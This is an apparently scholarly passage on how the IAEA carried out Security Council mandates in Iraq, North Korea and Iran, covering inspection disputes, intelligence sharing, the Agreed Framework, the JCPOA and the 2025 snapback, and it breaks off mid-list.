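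The inspectors told their Iraqi escorts to be at the hotel at 5.30 in the morning, without saying where they were going. In an office building in central Baghdad they found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned them in the early hours of the next day with some missing, but several inspectors had already hidden documents in their clothes. One was a progress report for the first half of 1990 that named Al Atheer as the place where Iraq would develop and produce nuclear weapons, and gave the programme's code name, PC-3. The returned trunks held about 1,300 of PC-3's technical reports. Iraq still maintained that it had only been studying what it would need if its leaders ever decided to build a bomb.

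The following day the team entered the headquarters of PC-3 and found personnel files and records of the network that had bought equipment abroad. This time the inspectors refused to give up the papers, and Iraqi guards kept them in the car park for four days. Iraq protested to the Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by copying personnel files (United Nations, *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, 1991). Ekéus answered that the files would show how Iraq had organised the programme. His reading seems the better one, because Resolution 687 covered research and support facilities as well as weapons, but an intelligence service would also want lists of scientists.

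*Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that the siege ended when Kay and Iraqi officials signed an agreement on how to inventory the seized material. It says the team left with over 700 rolls of film, 19 hours of video and some 25,000 pages of papers. Kay later spoke of 45,000 pages, which may include those in the trunks from the first building.

During the stand-off the team also reported its findings by satellite telephone to the US State Department, from which Gallucci, who was also in the car park, was on assignment. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, called Kay a CIA agent. The Council rejected the charge, but according to the Los Angeles Times (1992) the United Nations later officially apologised for the inspectors' conduct. Iraq had made the accusation before and would make it again, and it could now cite an actual contact with the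 US government in support.

### Whom the chief inspector answered to

Kay was on the IAEA's staff, but when he led a mission he was chief inspector for both the IAEA and UNSCOM. He carried documents in which Ekéus designated the sites, and signed them to make them official. When Iraqi guards fired near his inspectors in June, he telephoned Ekéus because UNSCOM belonged to the Security Council, and he thought only the Council could protect his team.

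Each evening he wrote a report and faxed it to both headquarters. He usually sent Vienna its copy first, but UNSCOM eventually staffed its New York office around the clock, so people there often read the report before anyone in Vienna did. After one mission the practice caused what he calls "a great turmoil", and he was ordered never to do it again, but he continued.

Gallucci's account shows why each side cared. Kay had faxed him the news that Iraq had secretly separated plutonium. Iraq had used a reactor that IAEA inspectors were visiting, so the agency could not say that the work had happened outside the area its inspectors covered. Gallucci telephoned Zifferero, the head of the Action Team, to ask what the agency would do, and remembers the answer as "probably nothing". He gave the agency until Monday morning, and when he heard nothing more, he told the UN Secretary-General, who told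 the Council. The agency was furious and insisted that everything would go through Vienna from then on.

If officials in New York could take a raw field report straight to the Council, the IAEA could not check its inspectors' work before governments acted on it, but if the IAEA could hold the report back, the Council might never hear about a failure that embarrassed the agency. Blix reported the plutonium to the Board on 9 August 1991, so the agency did not suppress the finding. However, Gallucci gives no date for the quarrel, so his pressure may have contributed to Blix's report.

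After the standoff in the car park, Blix told Kay that he could not lead another inspection, and Kay left the agency early in 1992. Kay does not give Blix's reasons, but he had ignored an order about reporting and was probably not surprised. He became one of Blix's harshest critics. Blix still gave him credit for his part in the inspections, according to a review of Blix's memoir by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

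### Vienna and New York

Kay told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that Blix, Zifferero and Perricos were convinced Ekéus and the intelligence agencies were conspiring to keep information from them. Kay blamed the problem on inexperience and poor equipment. Officials in Washington argued over what they could release, and briefers then took an agreed script to New York and then Vienna. The briefers refused to speak inside the IAEA's building, so its staff had to go to the US mission. Kay thought this was foolish because anything they told the agency would leak anyway, and because it made the inspectors look like visitors to an American office.

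He did not think that UNSCOM in New York received any extra information that mattered in the field in 1991. In later years, he believes, governments gave the IAEA less information than UNSCOM because they thought the agency was less determined. If so, the IAEA's more cautious manner, whatever its merits, led to it receiving less information.

Kay also told the intelligence services what his teams had found. Britain and the United States ran a support facility in Bahrain, separate from UNSCOM's own base there, and Ekéus instructed him to use it before and after inspections. Kay argued that analysts who saw Iraq only through photographs and intercepted messages made mistakes, and that their next tip would be better if someone who had been there corrected them. He took a Russian team member, a known KGB officer, to the facility and insisted that he be briefed too. But Kay grew uneasy as the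 exchange became more formal, and he tried to get information from France and Russia so that he would rely less on the United States and Britain.

Blix saw a danger in using inspectors with ties to their own governments. In The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs*, he suggests that Iraq failed to cooperate partly because it knew that some UNSCOM inspectors had described military sites to their governments, and that those sites could become bombing targets. He had also disliked finding that nuclear teams included weapons specialists whom UNSCOM had recruited from national laboratories and the IAEA did not know. Kay replied, persuasively, that the IAEA had almost nobody with experience of nuclear weapons, and that an inspector who has never seen a weapons programme may not recognise one.

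Officials and inspectors also disagreed about how politely to treat Iraq. Gallucci complains that when Blix visited Baghdad in July 1991, after the shooting, he showed sympathy for Iraq's objections to inspectors "looking where they weren't invited". Some safeguards inspectors told Kay that his surprise visit had put their lives in danger. Others at the IAEA thought it unfair to single out Iraq when Israel also had a nuclear programme. Dillon and Baute, writing ten years later, still hold that inspectors should use their right of access only when they need it. They call any denial of access illegal, but say that an inspected state's reluctance is occasionally understandable and that diplomatic persistence can overcome it.

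Blix changed his position quickly. Gallucci, who did not admire him at first, told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that Blix had "re-calibrated" the agency within about six weeks. By October, Blix was asking American senators for much of what Kay wanted. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq* (Blix, 1991), he called for satellite intelligence, access to undeclared sites, more unannounced inspections and enforcement by the Security Council. He differed from Kay over control, wanting a unit inside the IAEA to receive selected information from governments and the Board of Governors to supervise special inspections.

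Kay, like Ekéus, thought the Board unlikely to back tough inspections, and he points out that Iraq almost always had a seat on it. The Board did not receive his daily reports, but every IAEA member could read the formal report on each mission, and his secretary noticed that Iraq and Iran were always the first to ask for copies. Blix met regularly in Vienna with the governors from the Security Council's five permanent members, a group the IAEA's Statute does not mention. He used the meetings partly to complain about UNSCOM. They gave him political support, but also let those five governors see the work more closely than the rest of the Board could.

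### "No indications" and the unfinished verdict

In his reports to the Council, Blix kept to facts and gave no verdict on compliance. His October 1997 report strained that rule. According to Dillon and Baute, its central finding was that there were "no indications" that Iraq had succeeded in producing nuclear weapons, or that it still had a practical capability to make them or to produce meaningful quantities of weapon-usable material.

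The phrase describes what inspectors had found and leaves open what they might have missed. The agency had reason to be careful, since in 1995 it had discovered a crash programme after four years of inspections had given it no clear picture of it. Some gaps remained in 1997. Iraq denied ever having made engineering drawings or a realistic model of a weapon, which the Action Team found odd. The team therefore assumed the worst, that Iraq already knew how to build a weapon, and designed its monitoring accordingly.

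But Blix also reported that the remaining questions would not stop the agency from carrying out its monitoring plan in full. This was a judgement about what should happen next, and any government that wanted the Council to declare the nuclear search over could now quote the agency in support.

Russia, with sympathy from France and China, wanted the Security Council to let the IAEA concentrate on monitoring in Iraq, while the United States and Britain resisted. As a compromise, the Council said in a presidential statement of 14 May 1998 that it would adopt a resolution allowing this once the IAEA's Director General reported that Iraq had answered the agency's outstanding questions. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Hans Blix as Director General in December 1997, reported in July that a few points were still open, and the Council never adopted the resolution.

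Closing the nuclear file would not have ended the oil embargo, since UNSCOM still had unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons. But it would have shown Iraq that cooperation in one field brought some reward. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* reports that the Council reviewed Iraqi compliance forty times up to August 1998 and kept the sanctions in place each time.

Formally, the Security Council kept the decision on whether Iraq had complied, and the IAEA never declared that it had. In practice, the IAEA's firm finding of October 1997 made it harder for a permanent member to keep Iraq's file open on nuclear grounds, but the United States and Britain did so anyway.

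### Donated money, people and equipment

Blix told the senators that the money for the Iraq work came from special UN funds rather than the IAEA's regular budget, but that the size of the task strained the whole agency. The IAEA then had about 200 inspectors for almost 1,000 installations worldwide and about $60 million a year for safeguards.

Lack of money hampered both the IAEA and UNSCOM. Dillon and Baute complain that UNSCOM's chairman spent far too much time raising funds when he should have been running inspections. They estimate that carrying out the IAEA's full monitoring plan without donations from member states would have cost about $10 million, excluding services provided by the UN. That was a sixth of the safeguards budget Blix had described in 1991, a modest sum for a task that the Council treated as a matter of peace and security. They advise beginning such a task with too many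 resources and cutting back later.

Governments also lent centrifuge and weapons experts to help the agency read the documents from Kamel's farm, and the United States donated the devices that recorded where air samples came from. This help had narrow technical uses and did not necessarily give the donors influence. Intelligence gave them more, because by choosing what to share they helped choose where inspectors looked. Kay told the US Senate in 1991 that without allied data "we would not have been able to operate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*. He also told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that much of what the intelligence services thought they knew was wrong. Inspectors could discover such errors on the ground, which gave them some independence from their sources even when they had no other sources.

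### Two mandates come apart

In December 1998 the IAEA lost its access to Iraq over a dispute that was mainly between Iraq and UNSCOM. ElBaradei had just reported that Iraq was giving his inspectors the cooperation they needed, but Richard Butler, who had replaced Ekéus as head of UNSCOM in 1997, reported that Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM's inspectors. The IAEA's staff left with UNSCOM's, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. Iraq did not let the inspectors return.

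For the next four years the IAEA could not carry out the Council's mandate in Iraq. Iraq stopped sending the half-yearly declarations that the monitoring plan required. ElBaradei told the Council that the agency could not provide "any measure of assurance" that Iraq was meeting its obligations. In December 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and confirmed the IAEA's role, but Iraq refused to admit inspectors under it.

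The IAEA still had its safeguards agreement with Iraq. On 10 December 1999, ElBaradei told the Council that, since the inspections for the Council had stopped, the agency would resume separate checks of Iraq's declared nuclear material under that agreement. Iraq was slow to issue visas, so the visit planned for December took place from 22 to 25 January 2000. The inspectors verified stocks of low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium at one storage site at Tuwaitha. Iraq cooperated, and the IAEA made similar visits in the next two years.

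The IAEA could enter Iraq because its own treaty work required it, but UNMOVIC had no reason to go in apart from the Council's mandate. It therefore waited when the permanent members preferred to wait. Blix, who led UNMOVIC, had planned to announce in the summer of 2000 that his inspectors were ready to go. RFE/RL (2000), citing the Washington Post, says that the United States and other permanent members persuaded him not to, because they did not want a confrontation at that moment. More than half of the newly trained inspectors went home.

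The IAEA had far fewer rights under its safeguards agreement with Iraq than under the Security Council's resolutions. A safeguards inspector could count the uranium the government had declared, but could not search a factory or look for a hidden centrifuge. Iraq could have presented these visits as proof that it had nothing to hide. The IAEA guarded against this in its July 2000 report by stating that the inspection was not "a substitute" for its work under the Council's resolutions.

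### The aluminium tubes and the Niger documents

In resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. The resolution "requests" the IAEA to resume inspections but "directs" Blix and ElBaradei to report any Iraqi interference to the Council immediately, which is stronger language than the Council had used towards the agency's head in 1991. According to the summary of the resolution in IAEA (2002), the agency and UNMOVIC had separate mandates, and each could enter any site it wished to inspect. The agency no longer depended on another body's list of undeclared sites, but it still relied on UNMOVIC's logistics. The inspectors returned on 27 November, and in December the Action Team became the Iraq Nuclear Verification Office.

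The United States had by then accused Iraq of restarting its nuclear programme, relying heavily on two pieces of evidence. The first was Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which American officials said were for centrifuges. The second was a set of documents that appeared to show that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium. Britain had published a claim about uranium from Africa in September 2002, and President George W. Bush repeated it in January 2003.

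Iraq said it wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. The IAEA's inspectors examined the rocket programme, went through its purchasing records and interviewed the people who had worked on it. They asked why Iraq had demanded such precise dimensions, and found an explanation in a series of failed rocket tests and design changes. They also judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges. For this judgment the agency could draw on records from the 1990s, which described the centrifuges Iraq had built.

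The IAEA had been asking for evidence for some time but received copies of the Niger documents only in February 2003. Its staff compared the letters with genuine correspondence from the government of Niger and found that the form, contents and signatures did not match. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic". He also reported that, after 218 inspections at 141 sites, the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

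ElBaradei's findings contradicted the claims of the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council that had supplied much of the agency's intelligence and was about to go to war. On 16 March 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Iraq. The next day the United States advised the inspectors to leave, and the invasion began on 20 March.

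Blix later asked in his memoir why Cheney and others seemed to have "such disdain" for the IAEA's assessments. The Washington Institute's *Book Review Disarming Iraq By Hans Blix* suggests that the agency had been wrong about Iraq for too long before 1990. The agency's record before the Gulf War was poor, but inspectors then saw only what Iraq declared, while those of 2003 could go anywhere and had seven years of evidence to draw on. After the invasion the United States sent its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, first led by David Kay. In 2004 the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

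### The end of the mandate

The IAEA did not take part in that search. The United States and Britain, as the occupying powers, did not readmit its inspectors under the Council's resolutions. In June 2003, after looters had broken into the uranium store at Tuwaitha, the two powers let a small IAEA team check the material there under Iraq's safeguards agreement. As in 2000, the agency was allowed in to do its ordinary treaty work while its work for the Council was suspended.

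The IAEA's mandate in Iraq remained legally in force for four more years, although nobody was carrying it out. On 29 June 2007 the Security Council adopted resolution 1762, which ended the Iraq mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA with immediate effect. Fourteen members voted in favour. Russia abstained, objecting that the Council had never given a clear answer on whether Iraq had been free of prohibited weapons. The decision abolished UNMOVIC, while the IAEA lost only its mandate from the Council and kept its safeguards agreement with Iraq. The Council did not lift its ban on most Iraqi nuclear activity, imposed in August 1991 by resolution 707, until December 2010.

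## North Korea, 1993–2009: a Council request to monitor a freeze

The Council gave IAEA inspectors wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement offered. In North Korea, during the same decade, the agency tried and failed to use the strongest inspection right in its ordinary safeguards agreement. It then accepted a Council request to monitor a deal between North Korea and the United States, under which the inspections it had demanded would wait for years.

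### The demand for special inspections

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only on 10 April 1992. The next month it declared its nuclear material, including less than 100 grams of plutonium that it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation at its Yongbyon nuclear centre in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the leftover waste. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the samples matched neither each other nor the fuel's declared history. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an extract from a history published by the agency, says the analyses showed several operations. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it admitted, though nobody could tell whether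 the difference was grams or kilograms.

More waste samples would have helped to settle how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellite images showed two structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had left out of its declaration and camouflaged with trees. Agency officials briefly visited one site in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control, which they later learned also had an underground level. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts. Those doubts explain why inspectors wanted to investigate further, but they probably needed the American images to know where to look.

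On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for access to both sites. The safeguards agreement allowed "special inspections", in addition to routine ones, when a state had supplied inadequate information. Fischer describes Blix's request as the agency's first attempt to use this right at an undeclared location. Blix reported to the Board on 22 February, and it backed him on 25 February, although Ekéus and Kay had thought the Board unlikely to support tough inspections.

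North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said it would not change its position until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the IAEA secretariat "returns to its principle of independence and impartiality". On 1 April the IAEA Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported the breach to the Security Council.

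The Council answered on 11 May with resolution 825, which thirteen members supported while China and Pakistan abstained. It called on North Korea to reconsider leaving the treaty and to comply with its safeguards agreement, and asked Blix to keep consulting North Korea and to report back. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, set a penalty or give inspectors new powers. China's abstention suggests that a stronger text would have risked a veto. That September, Blix sent identical reports to the Council and the Board, according to his covering letter in UN Security Council (1993).

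### The Agreed Framework

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty on 11 June 1993, the day before it was due to take effect. But it kept obstructing inspections, and in May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its small working reactor. The agency had proposed an unloading method that would let inspectors work out how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and so how much plutonium North Korea could have made. North Korea instead removed the rods so hastily that, in Fischer's words, this analysis became "virtually impossible".

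In June the Board suspended technical assistance to North Korea, which then withdrew from the IAEA. The safeguards agreement still remained in force for as long as North Korea belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and brought back the outline of a deal. Robert Gallucci, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, led the American side in the negotiations that followed.

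The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy oil and the supply of two modern light-water reactors by an international consortium, at a cost of about $4 billion. North Korea would remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would comply fully with its safeguards agreement only after the consortium had completed a significant portion of the reactor project and before the consortium delivered key nuclear components. Fischer reports that people took this to mean inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the two waste sites.

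The freeze went further than the treaty, which allows plutonium separation under safeguards. But the deal postponed North Korea's existing obligation to prove to the agency that its 1992 declaration was complete. Fischer explains that Washington could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, but could not accept it making more, even legally.

### The Council's request and the Board's reply

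Blix briefed the agency's members on the deal on 25 October and the Security Council's members three days later. On 4 November the Council's President issued a statement on its behalf. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1995) reproduces the parts that concern the agency. The Council asked the IAEA to "take all steps it may deem necessary" to monitor the freeze, and to report on this work and on the safeguards agreement. It called the freeze "a voluntary measure" beyond what the treaty required, and said that the safeguards agreement "remains binding and in force". After hearing Blix, it also noted that monitoring the freeze fell within that agreement's scope.

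The Council issues a presidential statement without a vote, once all fifteen members accept the text. Governments generally treat it as a shared political position rather than a binding decision under Chapter VII. The statement of November 1994 therefore imposed no new obligation on North Korea, unlike resolution 687, which had imposed obligations on Iraq. If North Korea expelled the inspectors, they could appeal only to a safeguards agreement that it was already breaking.

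The form of the request mattered less to the IAEA, because its duty to assist the Council under their relationship agreement does not depend on a binding decision. A lawyer could argue that only a resolution triggers this duty, but nobody had to settle the question because the Board accepted the work at a special meeting on 11 November.

The Board "authorized" Blix to carry out all the tasks in the statement, as it later authorised work the Council requested in Iran. In 1991 the Board had only taken note of what he was already doing in Iraq. This time the Council had addressed the agency as a whole, not the Director General, and left it to choose the steps, so the Board had a decision to make. It asked Blix to report to it periodically and to the Council "as appropriate".

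Blix had objected to part of the bargain. He told the agency's members that an agreement between two states "could not replace, supersede or detract from" the safeguards agreement. He also told them and the Council that prompt cooperation by North Korea would be better for everyone, because the agency's ability to check the past depended on how much evidence survived. Fischer adds that the agency was "clearly not happy" with the delay, and that the deal hardly strengthened its inspection rights after North Korea rejected its first attempt at a special inspection of this kind.

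The case for accepting was still strong. North Korea expected to finish a larger reactor in 1995, which by Fischer's figures could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. American critics complained that the United States was paying North Korea to stop doing what it should never have started, but Fischer says none of them could offer a credible alternative. Blix assured the Board that inspectors could do the monitoring under a safeguards agreement anyway, and that the main addition would be reports to the Council. He expected it to cost little more than the agency was already spending in North Korea.

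He was right about what inspectors would do, but there was still a conflict over the work they would have to leave undone. In one statement, the Council had both declared the safeguards agreement binding and welcomed a deal under which North Korea would not fully comply with it for years.

### Eight years at Yongbyon

The freeze covered five facilities: the small reactor, the fuel fabrication plant and the plutonium separation plant at Yongbyon, and two larger reactors under construction, one at Yongbyon and one at Taechon. Blix defined a freeze as no operation and no construction. North Korea also had to store the spent fuel without separating its plutonium, and could do maintenance or move material only under the agency's observation. A technical team visited in late November 1994 and confirmed that all five facilities were idle.

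The agency kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously, usually two to four at a time. They installed seals and cameras, watched maintenance work and made short-notice visits to parts of the frozen plants. From April 1996 they checked the spent fuel rods as workers packed them into sealed containers. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1998), 97 per cent of the rods were in containers under agency seal when North Korea stopped the work two years later. The country had also agreed to a device that would record whether certain motors in the separation plant were running.

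This monitoring was enough to establish whether North Korea was making new plutonium at the five facilities. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, states that the IAEA was confident that operations and construction there had ceased.

North Korea refused most of the measures that would have revealed its past production. It would not let inspectors measure the plutonium in the spent fuel rods while workers packed them. The agency would therefore have to reopen containers later, at significant cost, and would get a less accurate measurement. North Korea also refused monitoring equipment on the liquid waste tanks and sampling in the separation plant, and it kept inspectors out of support buildings beside the frozen facilities.

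In September 1995 the agency gave North Korea a paper listing the records and materials the country needed to preserve. In a letter in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), Blix reported that the two sides had still not agreed on the paper, and that without an early agreement the agency might lose any chance of verifying the 1992 declaration. Two years later the talks had made no progress on preservation.

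North Korea's refusals followed from its view of the agency's legal position. The IAEA considered the freeze monitoring "a subset of activities" under the safeguards agreement, but North Korea accepted the inspectors only as part of its deal with the United States. In May 1995 it told the agency that technical talks had little point while its negotiations with Washington over the new reactors were deadlocked. It also linked the preservation of evidence to progress on the reactors. The agency did not run the reactor project, so its access depended on whether other governments kept their promises.

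The inspectors could still object when North Korea proposed something that would weaken the freeze. In June 1998 it said it planned to move 8,000 fresh fuel rods, enough to load the small reactor once, into the reactor building, supposedly for maintenance. The agency replied that this was incompatible with the freeze. It did not object to a heating and power boiler that North Korea wanted to build beside the reactor, as long as inspectors could visit the buildings involved. North Korea accepted this condition in May, but the following month it was still denying inspectors access to technical buildings at the site.

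The agency also kept control of its conclusions. It reported every year that it could not verify North Korea's declaration, even while Washington was defending the Agreed Framework against domestic critics. It also sent these reports to the Council, and a letter in IAEA (1999) still cites the 1994 statement as the reason for doing so. The agency's General Conference repeatedly expressed concern at North Korea's "continuing non-compliance".

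### The expulsion

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which North Korea later denied. The Congressional Research Service (2002) writes that American intelligence about such a programme had been accumulating since 1998. Cameras at five plutonium facilities could not have detected enrichment elsewhere. Gallucci had told Congress that the United States would support IAEA demands to inspect secret nuclear programmes, but North Korea allowed ordinary inspections only at declared facilities outside the freeze.

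The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and in December 2002 North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. It broke the agency's seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. Monitoring ended on 31 December. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in February the Board reported it to the Council once more. The Council discussed the matter in April but adopted nothing.

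### A second arrangement, 2007–2009

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later, in resolution 1718, the Council ordered it under Chapter VII to abandon its nuclear weapons and to give the IAEA more access than its safeguards agreement required. The access the Council demanded was close to what inspectors had been given in Iraq, but North Korea rejected the resolution, and the order brought no inspectors into the country.

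Inspectors returned through another deal. On 13 February 2007 North Korea agreed in the Six-Party Talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States to shut down Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil or equivalent aid. It then invited ElBaradei to visit, and in June it negotiated an "ad hoc" monitoring arrangement with an agency team. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007), the Board authorised ElBaradei on 9 July to carry out the arrangement, "subject to the availability of funds".

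This time the monitoring was "requested by the DPRK", as ElBaradei put it in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2007), and not by the Council. The agency had not budgeted for it, so he asked members for €1.7 million for 2007 and €2.2 million for 2008. He said verification should not have to rely on donations from individual states and that he would put the costs in the regular budget for 2009. Diplomats told Oneindia (2007) that envoys from the United States and the European Union, which wanted the deal to succeed, had pledged at least some of the money at the Board meeting.

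The inspectors arrived on 14 July and confirmed within three days that the same five facilities had shut down. North Korea now let them visit any location at the reactor, the fuel plant and the separation plant, and monitor the waste it had kept from them in the 1990s. But it declared that no nuclear fuel remained at the small reactor, where the agency had once sealed thousands of spent rods, except the fuel in the core and a few damaged rods. The separation plant also had a new line for turning plutonium into metal. The arrangement covered only the facilities that North Korea had shut down, so inspectors could not trace the plutonium beyond them.

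North Korea again used the agency's access to put pressure on other governments. In September 2008, during a dispute with the United States over how to verify its nuclear declaration, it barred inspectors from the separation plant. It readmitted them in October, after Washington removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. On 13 April 2009 the Security Council issued a presidential statement condemning a North Korean rocket launch. The next day North Korea ended its cooperation with the IAEA and told the inspectors to leave, although the agency had played no part in the dispute. The agency later reported to its members that it had had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009 (IAEA, 2010).

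## Iran, 2006–2026: Council requests, Board approval and a disputed mandate

The Security Council handled Iran differently from Iraq and North Korea. Between 2006 and 2010 it ordered Iran to stop work that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, and asked the IAEA's Director General to report whether Iran had stopped. The agency already had inspectors in the country under a 1974 safeguards agreement, and the same inspectors also checked whether Iran was complying with the Council's orders.

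### Two sets of duties, one inspectorate

The Council adopted six resolutions on Iran after the IAEA's Board reported the country to it in February 2006. In resolution 1696, of July 2006, it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Iran did not comply, and in December the Council repeated the demand in resolution 1737, under Article 41 of the Charter. That resolution also extended the demand to work on heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need, and imposed the Council's first sanctions on Iran. The Council added to the sanctions in resolutions 1747 (2007), 1803 (2008) and 1929 (2010), and restated its demands in resolution 1835 (2008).

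The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report by Director General Rafael Grossi, lists what the Council required. Some of these requirements repeat the safeguards agreement, but most go beyond it.

| Subject | Safeguards agreement | The six Council resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Iran may enrich uranium if it declares the plants and material and admits inspectors | Iran must suspend all enrichment and related research |
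| Reprocessing | The same conditions apply | Iran must suspend it |
| Heavy water | Covers reactors that use heavy water, but not the plant that makes it | Iran must suspend all heavy water projects |
| New facilities | Iran must send design information as soon as it decides to build, under a rule known as modified Code 3.1 | Iran must follow the same rule |
| Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | A separate agreement, which Iran signed in 2003 but never brought into force | The Council calls on Iran to apply and ratify it |

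In 2008, Iran had declared its Natanz enrichment plant and let IAEA inspectors measure the uranium there, as its safeguards agreement required. But it was still enriching uranium at the plant, which the Security Council had forbidden.

The Council asked for each report to go to the Board and the Council in parallel. The Board therefore saw the findings at the same time as the Council, which had not always happened with Iraq. Until 2015, as SIPRI records, the agency's regular assessments covered both the safeguards agreement and the Council's resolutions. The Director General reported whether Iran had suspended its work, and the Council decided what to do next.

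This arrangement needed no separate unit like the Action Team and gave the inspectors very little extra access. In resolution 1737, the Council ordered Iran to give the IAEA whatever access it requested to verify the suspension. Iran rejected the resolution, and the inspectors mostly had to rely on their rights under the safeguards agreement.

The Council also restricted the agency's ordinary work in Iran. The IAEA helps its members with reactors, medicine and farming, but under resolution 1737 it could help Iran only for medical, humanitarian, safety and similar purposes. The Board complied in 2007 by stopping or restricting about twenty projects. If the six resolutions are in force again, as some governments maintain, so is this limit.

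### 2015: the Council asks and the Board approves

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran agreed, among other limits, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors, and to keep no more than 202.8 kilograms of it. In return the other governments would lift sanctions. They wanted the IAEA to check that Iran kept to the limits, but a group of member states cannot assign the agency work just by agreement among themselves.

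Six days later the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and asked the agency to verify and monitor Iran's compliance (United Nations, 2015). As in Iraq, the Council addressed its request to the Director General, by then Yukiya Amano.

Amano took the request to the Board. At a special meeting in August the Board authorised him to monitor the deal, as far as funds allowed, and on 15 December it adopted a fuller resolution, GOV/2015/72. The resolution closed the Board's long inquiry into whether Iran had once worked on a weapon, as The Iran Primer reported in *UN Closes File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Work*, and put monitoring of the deal on the Board's agenda. Under paragraph 11, quoted in part in the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), the Board's earlier resolutions on Iran, going back to September 2003, would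 lapse once Amano reported that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal. He did so on 16 January 2016, and the six Council resolutions ended the same day.

The Board's approval hardly changed what inspectors would do, but it gave them an instruction from within the agency. Amano did not have to rely on his own reading of the relationship agreement, as Blix had in 1991.

The Board also dealt with funding, which the Council had not. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the deal and applying Iran's Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions from governments with an interest in the deal covered €4.6 million of that, or about 44 per cent, and donors had pledged enough to last until the end of January 2026.

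In paragraph 14 of GOV/2015/72, the Board also set an end date for its own involvement. It decided to keep the matter on its agenda until ten years after the deal's "Adoption Day", 18 October 2015, or until the agency reached its "Broader Conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, if that came sooner. Paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231 also set a ten-year limit, which fell on the same day, 18 October 2025. But under paragraph 9, Resolution 2231 would not end on that date if the six earlier Council resolutions had come back into force. The Board's resolution has no such exception, and this small difference had large consequences in 2025.

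### Snapback and the case for each side

The procedure for bringing back the six resolutions is called snapback. Under paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231, any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the old sanctions lifted. If it did not, the six resolutions would apply again as they had before 2015. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

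The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after withdrawing from the deal under President Donald Trump. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, objected that a state could no longer use the deal's procedures after leaving it.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) began the 30-day procedure for restoring UN sanctions on 28 August 2025. Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal in February 2021. According to the IAEA, it had since enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and built up a stockpile nearly fifty times the agreed limit. On 19 September only four Council members voted for a draft resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese draft to delay the decision for six months failed a week later.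 The 30 days ran out on 27 September, and the next day the UN Secretariat notified member states that the earlier sanctions resolutions applied again.

The UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) summarises the letters the two sides sent him. China, Iran and Russia make three objections.

- The E3 had broken their own commitments under the deal. Russia argues that a state in that position cannot use snapback without contradicting "the fundamental principles of international law".
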